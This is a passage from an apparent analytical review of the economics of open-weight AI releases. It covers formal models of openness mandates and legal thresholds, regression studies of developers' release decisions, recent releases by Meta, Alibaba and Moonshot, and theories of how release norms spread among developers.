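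A mandate can have worse results when the incumbent would otherwise have chosen Dominate. At k = 0.26, without a mandate, the incumbent charges 0.5 and sets openness at 1.41. A mandate that raises openness to 1.5 is enough to make the deployer prefer the entrant next period. The incumbent then no longer has a reason to keep its fee low to retain the deployer, so it raises the fee to 2.5. The deployer's first-period effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13, while its second-period effort rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. Total welfare, which counts all three companies' profits and the benefit to users, drops by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

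With these parameter values, the trap appears only in a narrow range of k, from about 0.257 to 0.267, and the paper does not analyse k above 0.267. Other parameter values widen the trap's range or eliminate it.

The trap also depends on the deployer's experience being useless with any other model. Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting first-period experience also reduce the cost of adapting the entrant's model, dividing it by 1 + k̂Q<sub>1</sub>, where k̂ is no larger than k. This makes the deployer harder for the incumbent to keep, so the incumbent has less reason to charge a low fee. In their calculation, the trap disappears once k̂ exceeds about 0.005, roughly a fiftieth of the k at which the trap arises, and Dominate disappears once k̂ exceeds 0.018. Engineers who have learned to test one language model can surely apply some of that to the next, so the trap looks fragile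 as a general argument against openness rules.

Another extension adds a fixed entry cost for the entrant. The incumbent can then restrict openness to make entry unprofitable and charge the high fee in the second period without a rival. With the values used in the table, a mandate that ends this exclusion raises welfare when entry costs are intermediate.

Nobody has measured k, but Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to do so. Researchers would randomly assign teams of engineers different amounts of practice with one model, then give them new tasks on that model and on a competitor's. They would estimate k from the saving on the familiar model and k̂ from the saving on the competitor's.

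### When the developer and the deployer merge

If the incumbent buys the deployer, the licence fee between them disappears and the application earns the full r per unit of use. The merged company also chooses full openness, because its own application business cannot switch to a competitor. But Xu and colleagues first assume that the merged company must keep using its own model, even when the entrant's would be cheaper to adapt.

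When the flywheel is weak, the losses from that restriction exceed the merger's savings. With the table's values, the merger raises the two companies' combined profit once k is above about 0.12 but benefits users only above about 0.17, so between those levels the companies would gain from a merger that leaves users worse off. If the merged company can use the entrant's model for part of its business, it still chooses full openness, and the harm is smaller.

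This fits Zuckerberg's 2024 claim that a release would not undercut Meta's revenue. But the economic model has only one deployer. A real company that owns both an AI model and applications has a reason to keep a very good model private, because rival application makers could use its weights.

These results are also hard to apply to open weights. Openness here includes documentation, tools and licence terms, so a well-documented closed API can count as fairly open. The fee is for a service that the developer runs, so a deployer that downloads the weights and runs them itself does not pay it. The economic model also has no competing inference providers. It therefore describes Alibaba, which publishes Qwen weights and also charges to host Qwen models, better than a developer whose customers can easily switch to another host. Habibi's result depends on the permanence of a release, but permanence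 has no effect on the outcome here because both developers want to be fully open in the second period anyway.

### A legal threshold for "open source"

The EU's AI Act waives some duties for developers who release models openly enough. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) examine how such a rule changes how much a developer releases. In their analysis, a specialist and the developer of a general-purpose model first agree how to share revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

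- **α<sub>0</sub>** is the model's performance before the specialist works on it, and **α<sub>1</sub>** is its performance afterwards. Revenue equals α<sub>1</sub>.
- **ω** is openness, from just above 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use).
- **θ** is the legal threshold for counting as open source.
- **p** is the cost of the duties that a developer must meet if it falls below the threshold.
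- **δ** is the developer's agreed share of revenue, which shrinks as it opens the model.
- **ε** is the reputation it gains from openness, and **h** is the cost of running the model, both per unit of performance.

The developer's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α<sub>1</sub> − α<sub>0</sub>ω − hα<sub>1</sub>(1 − ω) − p

with the final p applying only if ω is below θ. A more open developer earns less from sales and more from reputation. It pays α<sub>0</sub>ω to document the model and prepare it for release, but users take over more of the running costs. The specialist's cost of improving the model is (α<sub>1</sub> − α<sub>0</sub>)²/ω, so adaptation is cheap on an open model and almost impossible on a closed one.

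The penalty p makes the developer's payoff jump at θ. A developer just below the threshold gains by moving up to it, but the rule gives it no reason to go further. Firms that respond to the law should therefore publish exactly what the definition requires. Others will stay closed and incur the penalty. If both the threshold and the penalty are very high, a firm may withdraw its model.

The paper gives a numerical example with α<sub>0</sub> = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and h = 0.05. Without regulation, the developer stays almost closed, it and the specialist split the revenue about evenly, and each gets a payoff of about 0.048. With an openness threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the developer raises its openness to exactly 0.6. Final performance rises from 0.10 to 0.27, the developer's payoff to 0.058, and the specialist's to 0.109.

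The penalty makes both companies better off because it makes the developer's promise to open the model credible. Under the new arrangement δ is 0.97. Without a penalty, a developer with this share would earn 0.092 by staying closed and 0.058 by opening. It would therefore stay closed, leaving the specialist with only 0.003, so the specialist would refuse the deal. The penalty cuts the payoff from staying closed to 0.042, so the developer earns more by opening.

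Qiu and colleagues also derive a general formula for the smallest penalty that makes a developer comply:

p = θ(δ + α<sub>0</sub>/α<sub>1</sub> − ε − h)α<sub>1</sub>

This formula probably overstates the penalty needed, because it uses the same α<sub>1</sub> whether the model is open or closed, even though the specialist improves an open model much more. With the values from the regulated case, the formula gives a minimum penalty of about 0.20. Comparing the developer's actual payoffs gives a minimum of about 0.035, so a penalty of 0.05 is enough.

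Regulation helps both companies only when the model is weak to begin with. A strong model earns its developer a good income without a specialist's improvements, so a rule that makes the developer open the model transfers some of that income to the specialist. The rule may still be worthwhile if the aim is to help smaller companies build on strong models, but it will take a larger penalty to make the developer comply.

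Under the AI Act, p corresponds to the cost of the documentation that an open developer can skip. This waiver could lead many developers of the smaller models that can qualify to choose the same level of openness at about the same time, which researchers could mistake for influence between them. Jamison and Yu's *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* also treats openness as a choice among several features, which is closer to how companies decide.

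### Many rivals, safety, politics and norms

Unlike the models above, *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) analyses a race in which any number of developers decide at once whether to open their models. Each wants the largest possible lead over its strongest rival, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind. A developer that opens its model gains from the community's contributions, but its rivals also learn from the release.

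When all developers are closed, one gains by opening if the community's help is worth more to it than the boost its release would give the best rival's position. Developers that are well behind meet this condition most easily, because the leader has little to learn from them. Habibi's model also implies that weaker developers have more reason to open, but the argument here doesn't require customers or prices.

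In this model, other developers' releases affect a developer's decision only when they change who is leading or bring another rival close to the lead. Several developers could therefore open one after another simply because each is behind. Mladenovic and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to determine whether a stable outcome with at least one open developer exists, so no known method is fast in every case. With a handful of developers, ordinary software can find the answer.

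Safety barely appears in any of this work. Qiu and colleagues include the developer's cost of managing risks in α<sub>0</sub>ω, but not the harm misuse does to other people. Xu and colleagues leave safety out and say that a full evaluation of a disclosure rule should include it. A firm that expected to bear some of the damage would be less willing to open its model. In the invented example, an expected yearly loss of 30 from misuse would reduce the value of opening to 30, so the firm would stay closed with any lead above 3 points.

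Government policy can change the incentive to release open weights without any developer changing its model. If the United States banned Chinese open models, the best open model available to American customers would be weaker, so closed American developers would have larger leads and less reason to open their own models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* includes such politics in a formal model by giving each actor its own rate of finding a substitute for a withheld AI model. That rate depends on factors such as American chip controls and China's efforts to replace foreign suppliers. But the paper evaluates whether a release benefits society, and a company might choose differently.

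The model also leaves out norms, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. They note that firms may feel pressure to meet a legal threshold if they expect their competitors to meet it, even when the penalty is trivial. To add such pressure to the invented example, suppose developers come to expect openness of one another, and meeting this expectation is worth 50 a year to the firm in staff morale and reputation. Opening is then worth 110, and the firm opens even with its original lead of 10 points.

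A rival's release reduces the firm's lead, whereas a norm raises the lead at which the firm is willing to open its model. Either can result in the firm opening, so the cause cannot be inferred from the decision alone. The size of the firm's lead when it opened would be more informative. If its lead over the best open model had not shrunk, competition for customers is a poor explanation.

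## What release data show about developers' motives

In theory, a developer has more reason to publish its weights when its lead over the best open model is small. Past releases fit that prediction on average, but they are weaker evidence of developers' motives, because several motives would produce the same pattern.

### Leads and release decisions

Habibi took 86 language models from a list kept by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. All had scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning on which guessing earns 25 points out of 100. Habibi calculated each model's lead as its score minus that of the best open model available when it came out. Habibi then fit a linear probability model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict the chance that the developer opened the model.

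The table gives the results in percentage points. The standard error is the typical amount an estimate would vary from sample to sample.

| Difference between models | Change in the chance of open release | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Lead larger by 10 points | −10 to −11 | 2 to 3 |
| Score higher by 10 points, with the same lead | About 0 | 3 |
| For-profit developer instead of another organisation | −14, or −18 with Big Tech counted separately | 5 to 6 |
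| Google, Meta or Microsoft instead of another for-profit developer | +21 | 9 |

With the last two effects combined, a model from Google, Meta or Microsoft was about 3 points more likely to be open than one from a non-profit with the same lead. Habibi takes this as support for the theory that companies with many applications gain more from outside improvements. But the group has only three companies, and Google was opening small models while keeping its flagships closed, so Meta may account for much of the result.

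The regression compares different developers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their models closed and have also built many of the strongest ones. That alone would produce a negative relationship, even if neither company ever considered its lead when deciding what to release. Comparing models from the same developer would reduce this problem, but the regression has no variables for individual developers. Its standard errors also treat the 86 models as independent. A company's release policy often covers many models, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

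Caution about misuse could lead to the same release decisions as the pursuit of profit, because a developer that cared only about preventing misuse would also withhold the models with the largest leads. Habibi's finding that quality makes no difference at a given lead can't distinguish the two motives, because the added risk from a release and the developer's sales both depend on the lead.

### An openness index for models that are already open

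Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure what developers expect to gain. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. For each month they counted the developers on Hugging Face who had built on each model. The median count was 8 and the highest was 534. They took prices and test scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

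Their openness index is the average of six scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1:

- **Weights:** whether anyone can download them.
- **Licence:** 1 for standard open-source licences, 0.5 for custom commercial ones and 0 for non-commercial ones.
- **Data:** how much the developer discloses about the training data.
- **Architecture:** how fully the developer documents the model's design.
- **Fine-tuning:** whether people can fine-tune the model on consumer or research hardware.
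- **Inference:** whether the model runs on standard software without extreme hardware.

Every model in the sample scores 1 for weights, so the study can examine why some companies chose looser licences or fuller documentation than others, but not why they published weights at all.

The fine-tuning and inference scores also make large models look less open. DeepSeek R1 gets 0.416 and Llama 2 7B gets 0.750, although R1's MIT licence is far more permissive. Some scores do not follow the paper's rules. R1 gets only 0.5 for its licence, while Llama 3.2 3B gets 1, even though Meta's Llama licences are listed in the rules as an example of what earns 0.5. The six scores for Mistral Large average 0.333, not the 0.416 printed beside them.

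Artificial Analysis publishes a different openness index, in which models do not lose points for needing large machines. The index also covers closed models. On its scale of 0 to 100, OpenAI's closed o3 scores 6 and Ai2's Olmo 3 models score 89. A study using this index could include companies that decided against publishing weights.

### Openness and adoption

The adoption equation relates the number of developers who build on a model to its quality and openness. With Jamison and Yu's estimates, it is

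ln(s/s<sub>0</sub>) = 11.111q + 6.453O − 14.923qO + other terms

- **s** is the share of developers who build on the model in a given month, and **s<sub>0</sub>** is the share who build on none of the models in the sample.
- **q** is the model's test score, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **O** is its openness index.
- The **other terms** cover the price of using the model, whether it follows instructions, its count of developers the month before, its owner and the month.

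Collecting the terms that contain O gives the effect of openness on adoption:

6.453 − 14.923q

More openness goes with more adoption until the openness score q reaches 6.453 / 14.923, or about 0.43, and with less adoption above that level. At the median score of 0.169, raising one of the six openness scores by half a point increases s/s<sub>0</sub> by about 39%. At the highest score in the sample, 0.575, the same change lowers it by about 16%.

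Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models need more computing power than many developers have, so extra openness helps those developers less. Model size may account for the whole threshold, because strong models tend to be large, large models score lower on the openness index, and the equation has no variable for size.

The effect of quality raises the same suspicion. It equals 11.111 − 14.923O, where O is openness, so it is slightly below zero at the average openness of 0.758. Taken literally, this means that at average openness a better model attracts no more developers than a worse one. That makes sense if many people on Hugging Face want small models they can fine-tune cheaply. But the estimate is a poor guide to the commercial market, because a company that runs an unmodified Qwen model on Alibaba's cloud adds nothing to the Hugging Face count. The 0.43 figure is therefore not a reliable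 threshold for deciding when a developer should close its models.

The paper treats openness as settled before anyone knows the demand for a model, because training takes months and nobody can undo a release. That argument fits the weights better than the licence and documentation, which a developer can finish shortly before launch. In this sample, every score varies except the one for weights.

### Outside developers and the next model

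A second equation estimates how much outside developers improve the owner's next model:

q′ = 0.5137q + 0.0005E + 0.0335 ln(N) + other terms

Here q′ is the next model's score, E is the number of outside developers who have built on the current model, and N is the number of parameters in the next model. Having 100 more outside developers is associated with a score 0.05 higher. The average model in this part of the data had only 24, which corresponds to an increase of about 0.01, and the most popular had 178, which corresponds to about 0.09.

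The estimate comes from 62 pairs of successive models and is significant only at the 10% level. Jamison and Yu group their standard errors by owner, a method that needs many groups to be reliable, but they have at most five. The relationship may also arise because a popular model can bring its developer money and recruits, which would improve the next model even if the company learned nothing from outsiders' work.

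Habibi provides separate evidence that a release increases outside work. The study followed about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub around Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 and compared them with 4,800 contributors to projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' contributions rose by 40% to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and period. Interest in language models was growing quickly at the time, and Habibi avoids a firm causal claim. The increase is smaller but still present when the period ends before OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. Habibi excluded Meta's employees, so the result covers activity outside the company but doesn't show how much of it Meta could use.

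### Splitting the short-run return from the long-run one

In Jamison and Yu's theory, a developer keeps increasing openness until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Economists call this the first-order condition. With their estimates, it reduces to

κO = ϕX<sub>1</sub> + νX<sub>2</sub>

- **κ** sets how quickly the cost of openness rises, for example because competitors can imitate more.
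- **X<sub>1</sub>** is the number of extra developers that slightly more openness attracts now, and **ϕ** is what each is worth to the owner in the short run.
- **X<sub>2</sub>** is the improvement those developers bring to the next model, multiplied by that model's quality and discounted for the delay. **ν** is the weight the owner puts on it.

The full condition also includes a cost that rises as a model approaches the frontier. The estimate of that cost was almost exactly zero, possibly because the adoption equation already allows openness to become less useful as quality rises.

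Jamison and Yu estimate ϕ at 0.0303 (standard error 0.0163), which is not statistically significant, and ν at 1,724 (standard error 209), which is. The two estimates are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. For a next model of average quality, they imply a long-run return about seven times the short-run return, before discounting. Jamison and Yu conclude that developers open their models mainly as an investment in later ones.

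### Problems with the long-run estimate

The paper estimates the cost of openness and its returns in two steps because the two could not be estimated reliably together. The first step assumes that ϕ is 2.5, ignores the future and finds the costs that best reproduce the observed openness, which gives a κ of 105.41. The second step holds κ at that value and estimates ϕ and ν. The new ϕ is about one eightieth of the 2.5 assumed in the first step.

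The paper reports that the obvious remedy, putting the new ϕ back into the first step and repeating until the two steps agree, is unstable. Its formulas suggest why. When the frontier cost is zero, halving the assumed ϕ halves κ, which halves the next estimate of ϕ. Each round would therefore divide ϕ by about 80 again, shrinking it towards zero.

The paper also repeats the two steps from other starting values. Starting from 5 doubles κ, ϕ and ν, as the formulas imply. This is the same result in different units, so it is not a separate check. Starting from 1 should give a κ of about 42, but the paper reports 0.00155. This discrepancy suggests that the data do not determine the cost of openness.

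The absolute size of the estimates therefore means little. The ratio between the two returns is steadier, and the long-run return dominates from all three starting values. But X<sub>2</sub> is X<sub>1</sub> multiplied by the spillover, the next model's quality and a discount, so the two variables rise and fall almost together. The next model's quality is the main thing that distinguishes them. A company that improved quickly and favoured openness for an unrelated reason could therefore look like one investing in its future.

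The measured spillover does not help establish the long-run motive either. If it had been half as large, the estimate of ν would have doubled and the long-run return would have stayed the same. The size of that return is estimated from how open the developers chose to be. Jamison and Yu find more openness than current adoption seems to justify, and infer that the owners expected a later profit.

Politics or a release norm could explain the same excess. A Chinese developer might have chosen a permissive licence because its government favoured open models, or because its engineers would have been embarrassed by a restrictive one. The condition has no term for either reason, so their effects could show up in the regression as future profit. Hiring is harder to classify. A developer that opens its model to attract engineers is investing in later models, but not through the outside developers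 in this equation.

The theory does not explain openness above the 0.43 threshold. There, more openness reduces adoption, which makes both returns negative, so the owner should keep its model as closed as possible. The estimates of ϕ and ν use only 324 monthly observations in which calibrated openness is strictly between its limits, so they probably leave out models above the threshold.

Jamison and Yu checked their method on simulated companies. It estimated ϕ at 2.498 when the true value was 2.5, and was similarly accurate for ν. This is reassuring about the calculation, but the simulated companies all behaved as the theory predicts, and the test did not recover κ, the most doubtful part of the real estimate.

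### Qwen, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral

The authors also estimated the short-run value separately for four owners. OpenAI is in the sample but has no estimate of its own.

| Owner | Short-run value per developer (ϕ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.622 | 0.422 to 0.889 |
| DeepSeek | 0.379 | −0.191 to 1.700 |
| Meta | 0.069 | −0.032 to 0.224 |
| Mistral | 0.031 | −0.042 to 0.131 |

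Only Qwen's estimate is clearly above zero, and its interval lies entirely above Meta's and Mistral's. DeepSeek's interval is wide and includes Qwen's estimate, so the data do not show that the two differ. A larger immediate return for Qwen would be consistent with Alibaba's cloud business.

These estimates use the same ν for all four owners, so any differences in their motives can appear only in ϕ. Jamison and Yu describe Meta and DeepSeek as strongly oriented towards the future and Mistral as more balanced. They conclude that Qwen, like DeepSeek, is among the more future-oriented companies, even though it is the only one with a measurable short-run motive. These two findings about Qwen are compatible because its estimated long-run return is still larger than its short-run return. But the description of Mistral as more balanced depends on a short-run value that could easily be zero.

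### Openness near the frontier

In Jamison and Yu's data, models closer to the strongest model of their time are less open on average. Hardware requirements probably contribute to this pattern. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes two models whose weights Alibaba released in August 2026. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and a custom licence, while Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and a standard open-source licence. Under Jamison and Yu's scoring rules, the larger model would score roughly 0.5 for openness and the smaller one 0.75. About two thirds of that difference would come from the hardware needed to run and fine-tune the models, and the rest from the licence.

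Habibi's comparison of open and closed models is better evidence about the decision to publish weights, but it misses intermediate strategies. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) observes that some companies withhold the weights of their most advanced models and release older or lighter versions. Others release a reduced copy. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max handles only text and accepts shorter inputs than the version Alibaba sells, but a yes-or-no variable would count it as open.

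Meta's record appears to fit the decline. It released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at its release in April 2025. A year later it withheld the weights of Muse Spark, which scored 52 and trailed only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026).

Muse Spark was close to the frontier but had little or no lead over open models. By the end of April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored two open models at 54, and Meta still kept Muse Spark's weights private. Its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, only tied with Zhipu's open GLM-5.2, but Meta kept it closed too and sold it through its first paid API, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that selling access was not Meta's business. The change in that policy explains the closed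 weights better than a lead over open models does.

Alibaba's choices only partly fit Habibi's result. The company released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max when that model scored 58 and Moonshot's open Kimi K3 scored 60. In November it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, which outperformed Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives the model's size as 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max, so greater size was not the reason Alibaba withheld the weights.

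A small lead does not explain Alibaba's earlier decisions. In January 2026 it kept Qwen3-Max-Thinking closed even though the model scored 40 and the open Kimi K2.5 already scored 47, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026). It also kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Qwen3.8-Max was the exception in a line of flagships that Alibaba had kept closed since January 2025. Customers already using Alibaba's cloud may have paid for the closed models even when a better one was free elsewhere. If so, publishing the weights would still have cost Alibaba sales.

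Moonshot is the clearest exception to the rule that developers withhold models with a large lead. It published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46 in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, a November 2026 comparison of open-weight models. The best open model from any other developer in that comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scores 33. Moonshot sells coding subscriptions, so free copies of the model may cost it less than they would cost a company that sold only API access.

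## How one developer's release can change what others do

When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, no other developer's open model came close to it, so competition from a rival's free model is a poor explanation for the release. After the release, some developers could lose customers to a free model, others could build on it, and a few may have wondered whether they should publish weights too.

A release can lead other developers to publish weights through five channels:

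- **Imitation:** Developers that are unsure what to do copy a firm they respect.
- **Persuasion:** Advocates convince some developers that publishing is right, and once enough agree, the rest follow.
- **Expectations:** Users, staff and funders get used to open weights and press other developers for them.
- **Competitive response:** A free model threatens rivals' sales or standing, and they open their own models to keep up.
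- **Cheaper inputs:** Developers use the published code, training recipe or weights to make models they could not otherwise have made.

Of the ways one developer's release can change what others do, only imitation, persuasion and expectations count as norm diffusion. A firm may also open its model to keep customers, or because someone else's weights saved it the cost of training, without believing that developers should release their models.

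A major developer's choice can also lead others to do the opposite. A strong free model may remove a smaller developer's reason to train and publish a weaker one (crowding out). A closed release may prompt others to publish an open equivalent (reactive openness).

### What makes a practice a norm

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) study how norms spread among governments and define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. If every developer published its weights only to help sell its chips, releasing weights would be a common practice but not a norm. A release norm exists when a developer that withholds its weights can expect disapproval from people whose opinion it cares about.

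Researchers can't observe that expectation directly, but they can study the justifications it leads people to give. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States explaining why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. They argue that it would have had nothing to explain without an emerging norm against mines. They also insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to change. A researcher who treated a series of open releases as proof of a release norm could not then use that norm to explain the releases.

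A useful sign of the norm for releasing model weights is which choice developers feel they have to defend. OpenAI gave public reasons for holding back GPT-2 in 2019, which suggests that people in the field expected publication. When Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, it promised open models later. That promise may also have been a defense of withholding weights, or simply a message to customers.

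Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups, warns that a firm could present a restrictive release policy as social responsibility when its real purpose is to protect intellectual property. Even a false excuse is some evidence of a norm, though weak, because a company would have little reason to invent an excuse if nobody objected to closed models.

The norm of openness also competes with a norm of caution, under which a responsible developer withholds a dangerous model. Caution can spread through the same channels, so a respected firm's decision to withhold a model's weights may influence other developers as much as a decision to release them.

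Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear, specific norms tend to be more effective than vague ones, and the norm of openness in AI is vague. *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics* (Paris, Guo and Moon) finds no shared definition or expectation of openness. Critics have accused many companies of "openwashing", or calling a model open despite a restrictive licence or undisclosed training data. These accusations show that some people hold developers to a standard, but as long as that standard is unclear, a company can claim to meet it by publishing a small model and keeping its best one private.

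### Copying a respected developer

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike as they try to change. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Normative pressure comes largely from professions, whose members carry the same training from one employer to the next. In the mimetic process, organisations that are unsure what to do imitate others. Beckert (2010) points out in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that DiMaggio and Powell did not mean to give convergence priority over divergence. Their theory explains how developers might come to share a release policy, but it doesn't predict that they will.

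Before releasing a model's weights, a company cannot know how many outsiders will improve the model, how many sales it will lose or whether the press will blame it for misuse. If a respected rival releases its weights, managers may infer that the rival has looked into these questions and found the answers encouraging. Managers who follow the rival also get some protection from blame, since people forgive a mistake more easily when competitors made it too.

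In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) model people who decide in turn whether to adopt a practice that is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each person has one piece of private evidence and can see what earlier people did, but not what evidence they had.

Suppose the first two firms in such a sequence open their models. A third firm has evidence that opening is a mistake, but it opens anyway because the two earlier decisions outweigh its own evidence. The fourth firm knows that the third would have opened whatever its evidence, so it learns nothing from that decision and is in the same position as the third. It therefore opens its model too, as does every later firm. If each piece of evidence is right 70% of the time, the paper's formulas give roughly a one in four chance that the firms end up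 making the wrong choice.

This model assumes that the practice is worth the same to everyone, which is untrue of open weights. Nvidia can profit from a release that would ruin a company that depends on API sales. A sensible developer would therefore give less weight to releases by firms with different businesses, so imitation should be strongest among developers that make money in similar ways.

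It is also debatable whether this kind of copying spreads a norm, because the follower has only concluded that the practice is advantageous. It becomes norm diffusion when a developer copies the practice to look like a serious laboratory, or when people begin to defend it for its own sake.

Firms may also copy one another out of rivalry. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into those in which firms follow others that seem better informed and those in which they match competitors to avoid falling behind. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (Asaba and Lieberman, 1999) tried to separate the two using new soft drinks in Japan, reasoning that small firms should follow large ones if they are after information, while firms matching rivals should follow others like themselves.

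Honey drinks are an example of the first pattern. A maker of edible oils with a small drinks business introduced one in 1985, and it slowly gained popularity. The much better-known Suntory followed in 1986, and in 1989, 28 firms introduced honey drinks. Asaba and Lieberman found that, across the industry, firms entered brand-new product categories after larger competitors had, but in established categories they more often matched competitors with similar resources.

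If AI developers behave like soft drink companies, imitation of a respected leader should have mattered most when releasing a large language model's weights was new, and rivalry should matter more now. The comparison is a loose one, though, because a developer can't withdraw published weights the way a drinks company can drop a failed flavour.

### Persuasion and the tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. First, committed advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few governments. Once a critical mass has accepted the norm, it spreads quickly. Finally, people take it for granted and stop discussing it.

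The main example is women's right to vote. Between 1848 and 1930, the campaign persuaded 20 countries to adopt it, about a third of those that then existed. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so even where nobody at home was demanding it. Support for the ban on land mines spread much faster. About 60 governments, again roughly a third, supported it by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by December.

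Employees or managers who argue for publication inside their own company would be the open-weight equivalent of a national suffrage movement. The first developers to release weights should have such advocates. If a norm has taken hold, later developers should release weights without them, because they want to be seen as legitimate, to fit in, or to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink expect governments that are insecure about their reputation to adopt new norms most eagerly, and a new or struggling AI laboratory is in much the same position.

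When a company releases a model's weights and survives, advocates of open release can cite it as an example. They still have to make the case, as Zuckerberg did in his 2024 essay and Nvidia and the other signatories did in their July 2026 letter on open models. The letter gained signatories quickly, but that is poor evidence of a tipping point because signing required almost nothing of them.

Some adopters matter more than others. A country that neither made nor used land mines contributed little by renouncing them, while France and Britain, which produced them, may have helped the ban gain wide support. If advocates want the public to have frontier capabilities, the critical adopters are the developers at the frontier, because releases from weaker firms will not achieve that aim, however many there are. But the norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to join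 the treaty, and a few permanently closed developers likewise would not rule out a release norm among the others.

The one-third figure does not transfer easily to companies. Finnemore and Sikkink offer it as a tentative pattern and say that nobody has a theory of why tipping occurs or how to predict it. A third of ten leading developers is three or four firms, so one acquisition or change of chief executive could bring the number back below the threshold.

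### What users, staff and funders come to expect

A release can also change what customers ask of other developers. A bank that has run an open model on its own servers may ask its next supplier for the same arrangement. Amazon said it published Ergo because of customer demand.

Press coverage spreads the idea of open models further. Paris and colleagues collected 223 newspaper articles on openness in AI published in the United States, France and China between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 16 appeared before June 2023. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the annual totals imply that at least 73 articles appeared in the first three months of that year, compared with 59 in all of 2024. Far more customers and officials must have heard of open models as a result. However, many of the articles discuss risks, so the figures measure attention rather than approval.

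Staff, funders and conferences can also create pressure to publish. Partnership on AI describes several hypothetical scenarios. In one, a talented young researcher chooses an employer that lets her publish everything, because publications will advance her career. In another, a team discovers halfway through a project that publishing all of its work would be risky, but its grant requires it to. In a third, a conference rejects a paper because the researchers responsibly withheld their data. These scenarios concern research papers and data as much as weights.

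The pressure from staff may also be weaker than it appears. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) compared how academic and industrial AI researchers publish papers and code, and found quite different norms. Teams that included both leaned towards industrial practice. A researcher who moves from a university to a company may therefore adopt the company's view of openness instead of changing it.

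When a firm opens a model to avoid losing recruits, it is protecting its profits, but it is also responding to a norm, since it risks losing them only because other people believe weights should be public. Finnemore and Sikkink reject the idea that an action must be either norm-driven or rational, since people often calculate how best to respond to a norm. To distinguish the effect of a norm from ordinary competition, a researcher has to look at why staff or customers want open weights. A customer who asks for them because they are cheaper is part of ordinary competition, while an engineer who would take lower pay to work on open models is acting on a norm.

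### Competition and cheaper inputs

A competitive response can spread from firm to firm without any norm, as the earlier numerical example showed.

Firms may also match a rival before they have lost any sales. According to research on foreign investment described by Asaba and Lieberman, a company facing uncertainty limits its risk by copying its competitors, since it keeps up if the move succeeds and has only made the same mistake as everyone else if it fails. A developer might publish a model for the same reason, to avoid leaving all the outside programmers to one rival. It could instead cut its prices, train a better model or sell services that the rival's free model lacks.

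Open releases lower other developers' costs, which lets them do more without changing their goals. Published code saves engineers time, and a detailed training recipe helps them avoid failed experiments. Published weights save most of the cost of the original training, so a small team can release a derivative model soon afterwards, as DeepSeek did with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B.

When a developer releases model weights under a permissive licence, other companies can fine-tune them and keep the results private. A release may therefore produce more closed products as well as more open models, so the number of derivative models is weak evidence about whether a release norm is spreading.

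### Crowding out and reactive openness

Whether a major developer's release crowds out a smaller developer's depends on how far the smaller one has got with its own model. Suppose training a model costs 30 and publishing it would bring 40 in reputation and new business, provided it is the best open model available. The smaller developer would go ahead. Then a major developer publishes a stronger model, and the benefit falls to 20. If the smaller developer has not begun training, it cancels the project, because it would spend 30 to gain 20. If its model is finished, it still publishes, because the 30 is already spent and publishing brings 20.

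The same major release can thus lead to many open models over the following weeks and fewer new ones a year later. It can also increase the number of models on a hosting site while reducing the number trained independently, because a small developer may give up training from scratch and fine-tune the major developer's weights instead.

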